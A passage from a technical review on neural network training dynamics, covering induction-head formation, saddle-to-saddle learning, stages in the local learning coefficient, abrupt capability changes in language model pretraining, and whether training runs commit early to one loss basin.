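A transformer represents each token in a text as a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. For each position, the head scores that position's query against the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to that position's vector.

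Suppose the text so far is A B C A B and the model has to predict the next token. The last time B appeared, C followed it, so C is a good guess. An induction circuit makes this guess in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at position 3 now records both that its own token is C and that the token before it was B.
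2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, B. This query matches keys that record B as the previous token, and only position 3 has one.
3. The induction head copies C from position 3 and raises the score of C as the next token.

If the match at position 3 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of its attention on position 3. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together. A standard one-layer transformer cannot implement it, because the key at position 3 must depend on the token at position 2, and only an earlier layer can put that information there.

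### The gain in in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to predict later parts of a text better by using earlier parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured this ability as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which covered about 1–2% of training for the large models. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the jump.

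The "bump" that Olsson and colleagues describe in the loss curve at this point is a period when the loss falls faster, not a rise. The loss did rise on some tokens. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and the models got worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted that the earlier pattern would repeat. Averaged over all tokens, the loss kept falling, so the curve shows no sign that the models crossed a loss barrier.

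Two experiments support a causal link between the heads and the gain. Removing the induction heads from small models without other kinds of layer took away almost all of their in-context learning. The second experiment changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous position:

new key at position j = s·(key at j) + (1 − s)·(key at j − 1)

The model learns the share s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a head no longer depends on an earlier layer for information about the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

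The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each, and did not remove heads from the full-scale models. They also note that something more general, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the gain.

None of this tests early commitment. The altered models had a different architecture, and so a different loss surface, from the first step. The experiment shows what the gain depends on, but not when an ordinary run commits to a basin. Olsson and colleagues also found that the path of each model's predictions turned sharply during the transition. But they plotted losses on individual tokens rather than weights, so the turn need not mean a change of basin.

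### Three parts that depend on one another

A previous-token head does little to reduce the loss unless a later head uses its output, and the later head has nothing to match without that output. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested whether this dependence explains why induction heads form suddenly. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences, each containing two labeled handwritten characters followed by a third of the same kind as one of them. The network had to predict the third character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to read them from the context.

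The network first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. It stayed on that plateau for a long time, then quickly reached 99.99%.

The researchers then retrained the network while clamping parts of the circuit. From the first training step, they replaced some of the network's internal activity with what a finished circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the remaining parts.

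| Part supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
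| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The sudden drop therefore comes from three subcircuits that each learn smoothly when the other two are already in place. The role of copying was surprising because earlier accounts had treated it as easy. Different features of the data also affect different subcircuits. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching, adding more labels slowed the learning of copying, and both changes delayed the drop.

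A toy model with three parameters, a, b and c, shows why training can progress slowly at first and then very fast. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², which is zero only when abc = 1. If all three parameters start at 0.1, the slope that pushes a upward is about bc, or 0.01. If b and c are already 1 while a is still 0.1, the slope is 0.9, about 90 times as steep. Each parameter speeds up the others as it grows.

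Clamping shows why the change is sudden, but not whether the network could still have ended elsewhere. A side experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to answering that. Each of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task when the other seven were switched off, and the head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network. Its lead may come from the starting weights, which were the same in all these runs. The other heads did not follow this pattern, since the second-strongest head in the full network was the third slowest on its own.

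*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a similar transition to even fewer variables. In a simplified setting, 19 quantities described the trained weights, and three of them made up the induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head emerged in nearly the same way, slightly sooner. Training can therefore reach the circuit along a low-dimensional path. Because the experiment ruled out every other path, it cannot show how strongly an ordinary run is constrained to this one.

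### Leaving a saddle

The long plateau may come from a saddle, a point where the slope is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Singh and colleagues proved this for a three-factor version of the model and suspect the same is true of the transformer. In saddle-to-saddle learning, training passes close to one saddle after another, and a new stage begins each time it leaves one.

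A linear network with two input features is enough to show the process. The first feature passes through weights a and b and should come out multiplied by 4. The second passes through c and d and should come out unchanged. The loss is

L = ½(4 − ab)² + ½(1 − cd)²

If all four weights start at 0.01 and training takes very small steps without noise, the result is:

| Time | ab (target 4) | cd (target 1) | Loss |
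|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4.6 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The network learns the stronger feature first. Training then slows near the saddle where a and b are 2 and c and d are 0, with a loss of 0.5. Moving c and d to 0.1 and −0.1 would raise the loss to 0.510, but moving both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490. Training follows the second direction, and the loss falls along the whole straight line to the solution where c and d are 1. The network therefore crosses no barrier to reach the new stage, although the change looks like an escape. Training slows beforehand because the loss surface is almost flat near a saddle.

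The loss barrier formula measures loss against a sloping baseline, so it gives a barrier of about 0.065 on this line even though the loss only falls. Induction heads form while the loss is still high, so a test comparing the network before and after they form should count only an actual rise in loss as a barrier.

The network can also reach a different solution from the same saddle. The loss depends on c and d as it does in the two-weight valley, so the network could equally well finish on the other branch, with both at −1. At time 0, lowering c and d by 0.02 each sends the network to that other solution. At time 3, it takes almost 0.2 each, although the network has learned only 4% of the second feature and the loss has barely changed. Which solution the network reaches can therefore become hard to change well before the new stage is visible.

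It is unclear how far this carries over to transformers. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) traces the theory from simple linear networks to nonlinear ones. For nonlinear networks, it analyzes the escape from the first saddle and cites experiments in which deep networks show several plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no proof yet covers all of training in deeper networks.

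*Focus and Dilution* (2026) extends the analysis to a simplified attention model that starts from small weights. Near the first saddle, this model has a single direction of escape, set by the long-run frequencies of tokens in the data. That favours a fixed route, at least for the first stage. Smaller initial weights lengthen the time near the saddle, but only logarithmically. In the two-feature network, starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 delays the second stage by about 2.3 units of time.

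Noise is not needed to start each stage either. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that SGD noise does not fundamentally change the sequence of stages. The random movement along a feature is largest before the network has fully learned that feature. But their analysis assumes that the layers are already aligned with one another and balanced in size, which leaves out much of what might separate siblings near a fork.

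### Stages in the local learning coefficient

There is no known list of saddles for real transformers, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) looked for stages in the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower where the loss landscape is more degenerate. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and treated each plateau as a boundary between stages. Their language model had two attention layers and about 3 million weights.

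| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

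During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the vectors, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. This resembles the hidden growth of the Fourier circuit before grokking. It also suggests that, thousands of steps before the circuit worked, training had begun to determine which heads would form it.

The match between the stages and the changes inside the model is good evidence that the LLC tracks something real. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions with other random seeds, and in a second, smaller transformer the LLC showed boundaries that did not appear in measures of curvature. The exact boundaries depend partly on method, because the researchers look for plateaus in the LLC against the logarithm of training time. On that scale, the same change per step gives a slope ten times as steep at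 step 10,000 as at step 1,000.

But a stage boundary is not a loss barrier, because the LLC curve describes single checkpoints and not the loss between them, as in the grokking runs of Cullen and colleagues. A plateau means only that the estimated complexity stopped changing for a while. The weights may have kept moving steadily along a valley in the loss landscape. The researchers defined stage boundaries by analogy with Bayesian learning and did not measure loss barriers.

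The language model's LLC fell during LM3, which is a further puzzle because in saddle-to-saddle theory each stage adds complexity, as the second feature does above. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, an agent learned to reach a goal on a grid, and its LLC rose each time its performance improved sharply, which agrees with the theory.

The LLC also fell late in training in Hoogland and colleagues' second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. Many weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero, which probably explains part of the fall. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory fully explains stages in which the LLC falls.

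Models that go through the same stages in the same order do not necessarily share a basin. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in much the same order in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, even across model families and training data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the same text in four different orders and found the same sequence of phases with all four. Yet separately trained models can follow the same sequence and still have a large barrier between them, as Li and Shen found for two Pythia-1B models before alignment.

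### General solutions that fade

Later training can also replace a general method with a narrower one. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, where each output was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The weights defined the task and came from a fixed set, and the transformer had to infer the task from the context.

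It could do so in two ways. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task. The specialized method assumes the task is one of those used in training and works out which. Suppose there is only one input, the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, and the first example pairs an input of 1 with an output of 0.8. With the noise level in the paper, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.71. The specialized method estimates 1.00, which is better if the task comes from the training set. If the true slope is 0.8, the ridge regression estimate gets close to it with more examples, but the specialized method's estimate stays at 1.

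With an intermediate number of training tasks, the transformers first became more like ridge regression and then specialized in the training tasks. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, which is roughly the reverse of grokking.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a shifting tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Ridge regression is the simpler solution, with the lower LLC, but the specialized method fits the training tasks better. The tradeoff favors ridge regression early in training, when simplicity matters more, and the specialized method later, as accuracy becomes more important. Their LLC estimates support the complexity ranking, but their explanation of the timing is based on Bayesian learning and doesn't cover how SGD gets from one solution to the other.

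The result counts against the strong form of early commitment if "refines" means keeping the same method, but it leaves the question of basins open. The specialized method has a lower training loss, so the transformer could have reached it by going steadily downhill. The number of tasks also differed between runs from the start. A sibling test run when the loss on new tasks is lowest would show whether the turn toward specialization was already fixed.

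### When the training data matter

If a training run passes through stages, the same example may have different effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the loss on another. They first studied a linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. More weight on "dog" lowered the loss on "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but raised it once the network had moved on to telling mammals from birds.

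Influence also peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. The theory behind this prediction imagines the probability over weight settings split between two solutions, with a share p on one of them. The split adds a term of size

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on the first example) × (change in loss on the second)

If one loss differs by 2 between the solutions and the other differs by 1, the term is 0.5 when the shares are equal and 0.18 when they are 90% and 10%.

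A peak in influence doesn't necessarily mean that a network jumped between two basins. The linear network in the same paper is a counterexample. Lee and colleagues derived its influence curves directly from how strongly it had learned each distinction, and networks of this kind can pass from saddle to saddle while the loss keeps falling. In small language models, the influence of tokens that complete a repeated pattern also changed suddenly around known stages. That shows when the models learned the pattern, but a single run is at only one point in weight space at a time, and a peak in influence doesn't show that it could have reached two different basins from there.

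Lee and colleagues also removed examples from the linear network's training for short periods. The loss changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in influence. This intervention in the middle of training shows that some periods matter more than others for learning a distinction. But it measured a difference in loss, which may reflect a delay, so it is not a sibling test. Once the missing example returned, this simple network would probably have learned the same function.

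In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reweighted the data throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest correctly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second rule and fails the first. Reweighting the data to raise the LLC of the unwanted solution changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

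So the data can determine which algorithm a network ends up with, even when both fit perfectly. The changes to the data applied from the first training step, so the results don't show when the network committed to one algorithm. Wang and Murfet leave changes during training to future work. A direct test of commitment would be to reweight the data at successive checkpoints of one run and find the last checkpoint at which this still changed the algorithm.

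### Induction heads and the stability of siblings

These transitions matter to the claim of early commitment only if they come after siblings stop diverging. The best data on timing come from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), which examined ten checkpoints from each of three open models with about 1 billion active weights. One of the three, OLMoE, has 7 billion weights in total but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

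The study separates induction heads from attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. For each model, the table gives the first checkpoint with at least three strong induction heads and the first checkpoint where half of all heads were sinks.

| Model | Training data | Total tokens | Induction heads by | Half of heads are sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
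| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 300 billion | 6 billion (2%) | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 3,048 billion | 23 billion (0.8%) | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 5,117 billion | 20 billion (0.4%) | 419 billion |

These dates are upper limits. Pythia's previous checkpoint in the study was at about 1 billion tokens, and OLMo already had two of its three final induction heads at 10 billion. OLMoE's earliest released checkpoint is at 20 billion, so its heads may have formed much sooner. The later dates for models trained on DCLM, a more recent collection of web text, may therefore be due as much to missing checkpoints and differences between the models as to the data.

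Most of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues trained stopped diverging between 1.5% and 20% of the way through training. If language models stopped diverging at similar fractions of training, induction heads would usually form before that point.

Percentage of training is a poor measure of timing, though, because training the same model for ten times as long would make the same event look ten times earlier. The order is less clear in steps, since Pythia's induction heads formed between steps 512 and 3,000 and ResNet-20 siblings became connected from about step 2,000.

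Attention sinks are a better candidate for a late transition. In OLMo, the share of heads with attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, or 4% to 9% of training. The growth may have been gradual even though it looks abrupt on a plot of checkpoints, because the two checkpoints are nearly 150 billion tokens apart. In the other two models, the share rose steadily.

The induction circuit also kept changing. Xu compared the heads that first passed the test for induction with those that passed it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had lost the pattern almost completely by the end. The test somewhat overstates the turnover, because some early heads that stopped passing it still contributed, having switched to detecting repeated tokens.

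A circuit can form early, but the heads that run it can still change. Such a change is hard to call refinement, although one circuit can replace another without a rise in loss, as in grokking, and Xu did not measure loss barriers.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that branches sibling runs around the formation of induction heads and measures the barrier between their end points. Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning. The closest pretraining result is from Speck and Shepard, whose small language models ended with a low barrier after a single early difference in their data. That difference is a much smaller disturbance than a new data order, so the result does not show whether the barrier would still have been low if the models had seen all the remaining text in different orders.

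The missing experiment would take little compute on the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. Researchers could branch the model at step 5,000, before previous-token heads form, and again at step 20,000, after the induction heads are in place, and train the siblings from each branch on different data orders. If the siblings from step 5,000 ended with no barrier between them, the induction heads would have formed after the basin was fixed, and a line between the weights before and after the transition would then test the strong form. If only the siblings from step 20,000 stayed connected, further branch points in between could show whether the basin was fixed before, during or after the circuit formed.

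## Abrupt capability changes in language model pretraining

Researchers have reported many abrupt changes in language models besides induction heads, but these reports describe three different things. An ability may be missing from small models and present in large ones, it may appear suddenly during a single training run, or it may only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it.

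A jump in capability could be a change of basin only if it happens within a single training run. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so no straight line through weight space connects them and no loss barrier can be measured between them. A scoring rule applied after training doesn't change the weights, so a jump that comes from the scoring rule isn't a change of basin.

### How a metric can produce a jump

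Exact match, a common scoring method, counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a token right (p) | Exact match on ten tokens (p¹⁰) | Loss per token (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
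| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

As p increases from 0.50 to 0.80, exact match rises only from near zero to about 0.11, and it then reaches 0.60 when p is 0.95. Most of the fall in loss happens while p increases from 0.50 to 0.80.

A pass mark makes a gain in ability look more sudden than it is, as accuracy does with grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a model's underlying score grows smoothly with the logarithm of its size, but the reported ability appears all at once when the score passes a threshold.

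The debate over abrupt capability changes began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that nonlinear and discontinuous metrics create many of these jumps, and that continuous metrics turn them into smooth curves. Du and colleagues then related abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear once the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. If so, some jumps across model sizes may occur during the training of larger models, at a loss that smaller models never reach.

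*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of abrupt capability changes. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during single runs. The review leaves open which of these reflect a real change in how the model works.

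### Sudden grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied an abrupt change that occurs within a training run and does not depend on the choice of metric. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, from three random seeds. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000.

Two changes took place during the drop. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measure it by how well the attention weights alone recover the grammatical links in a sentence. This measure rose sharply and then levelled off. Accuracy then jumped on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Both changes were still abrupt when the researchers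 used continuous metrics and when they plotted the changes against the size of the model's weights instead of the number of training steps.

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention structure, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on hidden words + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

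| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. This is good evidence that the jump in grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, although a penalty that restricts attention so directly could also harm grammar in other ways. Rewarding the structure gave the highest loss of all, so more structure was not always better.

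The loss on hidden words fell throughout the transition, so the ordinary runs show no sign of crossing a barrier. The transition also came early, and the drop was over 3% of the way through Chen and colleagues' million-step training schedule. Many image classifiers have not settled on a basin at that point in training, so the grammar jump may be part of how BERT settles on one.

### Delayed generalization in OLMoE

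OLMoE's induction heads formed within the first 0.4% of training, but the model also provides a better candidate for a late transition. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for grokking at ten evenly spaced OLMoE checkpoints. OLMoE saw most of its text only once, so it could not memorize by repetition as small grokking networks do. Li and colleagues instead count a training passage as memorized from the checkpoint where its loss becomes low and stays close to its final value, even if the model has not yet seen that passage.

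Researchers grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, and matched each group to the most similar training passages. In mathematics, the model began answering questions correctly long after it had memorized the matching passages, and the delay was longer for passages it memorized later.

| Passages memorized by step | Matching questions answered correctly from step | Reported delay in steps |
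|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, roughly a tenth of training. The first delay spans a single interval, so the true delay could be close to zero. The second delay must be between 245,000 and 485,000 steps, so the longer delays are real under these definitions. But ten checkpoints are too few to tell whether any of the improvements was sudden.

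The way Li and colleagues grouped the questions also guarantees a jump in accuracy. A question belongs to the group for step 490,000 only if the model gets it wrong at step 370,000 and right at every later checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to go from 0% to 100% between those two steps. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the model learns to answer ten more at each checkpoint. Overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but the accuracy of each group of ten jumps from 0% to 100%.

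Before each test, Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the checkpoint to follow instructions, because a raw pretrained model often fails to answer in the required form. The scores therefore come from the tuned copies, and a later checkpoint may score higher because it has learned more or because the tuning works better on it. The results persisted when they changed how many weights the tuning could adjust, but that does not distinguish between the two explanations.

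Their measurements of routing avoid both problems because they require neither benchmark questions nor tuning. Each layer of OLMoE sends a token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the routes that related passages took through the experts kept becoming more similar. A separate small model that the researchers trained from scratch behaved the same way. So OLMoE kept reorganizing its computation after the loss had levelled off, much as small networks do before they grok, and in both cases the reorganization could have taken place within one basin.

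### What independent runs have in common

If a transition happens at the same time in many independent runs, chance events in one run are unlikely to have caused it. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for such regularities in 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size and spread, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states.

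In 48 of the 50 runs, the model went through the states in order without returning to an earlier one. Models with 160 million weights changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with less than 2,000 steps of variation between seeds. The other two runs, both with 410 million weights, had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weights left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy suffered. Even so, the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy from its states until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

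Some of this regularity comes from the method and the training recipe. A model with five states will divide training into phases even if the weights change smoothly. All the runs also followed the same learning rate schedule, and their internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, just as the warm-up ended.

Runs that pass through the same phases can still become less alike. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models' next-token predictions diverged sharply between about step 256 and step 2,000, as the models learned to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling.

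*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* also used a five-state hidden Markov model to identify phases, fitting it to training runs of language models with 14 million weights. It compared a random data order with three that sorted the text by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The language models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, and only the time they spent in each phase changed.

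Going through the same sequence of phases did not guarantee that the finished models had the same abilities. Averaged over sizes up to 410 million weights, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 percentage points. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific papers and web pages, so the linguistic properties may not have caused these differences.

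Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, examined what changes after the first tenth of training. In six Pythia runs with 160 million weights, they skipped each of the ten interior layers in turn and counted how often the model's most likely next token changed. On average, skipping a layer changed that token 29% of the time at step 14,000 and 37% at step 143,000, and the rate rose in every run. The ranking of layers by how much skipping them mattered stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two checkpoints.

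The increase came mainly from the layers making larger changes to the vectors passing through them. The size of these changes relative to the vectors grew from 0.39 to 0.59. When Tao and colleagues added equal-sized disturbances at both checkpoints, the later layers responded slightly less at the end of training. The larger OLMo-2 7B became less sensitive to skipped layers over training, so the rise in Pythia does not occur in every model.

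This looks like refinement, since the division of labour between layers stays roughly the same while their contributions grow. At step 72,000 the average was 33%, about halfway between the values at the two ends, with no sign of a sudden change. Yet three of the four changes of state that van der Wal and colleagues found at this model size fall between steps 14,000 and 143,000. A change of state in the hidden Markov model can therefore be much smaller than the word "phase" suggests.

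The shared sequences are good evidence that the data, architecture and training schedule drive these changes. But like the stages of induction-head formation, they do not show that the runs are in the same basin.

### Abilities that appear in only some seeds

Training runs can go through the same broad phases and still differ in particular abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss.

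The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. If successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%, raising the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the average score from 42% to 58%, but the most common score from 10% to 90%. In this account, both sides of the emergence debate are partly right. An individual model either has the ability or lacks it, whatever the metric, but the size at which the ability first appears depends partly on luck.

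Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between models learning grammar. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. All 80 models had the same architecture and training data, so neither can explain which rule a model learned.

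Their experiment with larger models is less informative about pretraining. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion weights, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some of the 80 copies scored close to 0% and the others 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the split largely reflects whether a copy learned to produce a valid answer at all.

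Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied full pretraining runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the same ten seeds at five model sizes as van der Wal and colleagues. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned it, but some smaller ones never did. The training step at which models learned the task varied widely between seeds, and larger models tended to learn it sooner.

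The probability of the correct token jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, so a pass/fail threshold did not create the jump. However, each result comes from a single prompt. The jump came at different times for different prompts on the same task, and an average over many prompts might rise more smoothly.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what the model lacked just before the jump. They recorded the attention patterns of the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the ability. The rest of the network therefore needed little further change, so the last step may have been a fairly short move in weight space. However, the test changes attention on one prompt rather than the weights, so it cannot rule out a barrier between the two checkpoints.

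In a simpler task, where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, a transformer's loss fell in steps as the model learned one output after another. The order differed between seeds. A common sequence of broad phases in language models could easily hide this kind of variation.

### When the outcome is settled

Differences between seeds show that more than one outcome is possible, but they don't show when a run settles on one. The seed usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the runs differ from the first step. If a model never learns to repeat a string, its failure may have been determined at the start of training or only halfway through.

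Some existing models could help distinguish these possibilities. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used variants of the 160-million-weight Pythia that differ only in their starting weights or only in their data order. If runs with the same starting weights acquired different abilities, the starting weights alone did not determine the outcome. Measuring the barrier between such runs would be a sibling test that branches at step 0.

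Nishida and colleagues measured how far each training example moves a model toward its final weights. In a run with 1.4 billion weights, the average movement was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000, so the model still had a good distance to move after the first quarter of training. Literature contributed relatively more early on, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. By the end, 8–10% of examples moved the model away from its final weights. The measure takes the final weights as given, so it cannot show whether the run could have ended at different weights.

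The penalty experiment with BERT comes closer to showing when a network commits to a strategy. Chen and colleagues penalized the attention structure throughout training in some runs and removed the penalty at various steps in others. After a brief penalty, such as one lasting 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. But at around step 6,000, the penalized models learned an alternative strategy, with its own drop in loss. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the structure never rose sharply, and the models ended up worse at predicting hidden words. Removing the penalty during the switch to the alternative strategy produced the worst models.

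In these runs, the models lost the chance to develop the structure well before step 20,000, when it normally appears. Similarly, in the grokking runs of Lin and Wang, temporary changes in weight decay stopped affecting where the networks ended up long before generalization became visible. However, the penalty had altered the BERT runs from the first step, so the timing may not apply to ordinary training. The experiments were also limited in length, and the blocked models could have been on a long plateau that they would eventually have left.

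Measuring the loss along the straight line in weight space from a blocked model to one released early would help to tell these explanations apart. The blocked model has the higher loss. If the loss only falls along the line, no barrier separates the blocked model from the better solution, and slow progress across a nearly flat region becomes the more likely explanation.

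## Fine-tuned language models that reach different basins

If pretraining settles a network's basin for good, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model should all be in the same basin. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found this for image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned copies on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings, and saw no drop in performance along the straight line in weight space between two copies. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical weights. The fine-tuned copies were also closer together. On clip art they ended 178 units apart, compared with 822 for networks trained from scratch.

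Neyshabur and colleagues infer that pretraining enters a basin partway through and that fine-tuning stays in it. Their evidence for the timing is weaker. When they fine-tuned from different pretraining checkpoints, final accuracy stopped improving at about checkpoint 10 for drawings, but not until about checkpoint 60 for photographs and clip art. Entering a basin at a single moment would not by itself explain why that point depends on the fine-tuning task.

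### A hundred copies of BERT

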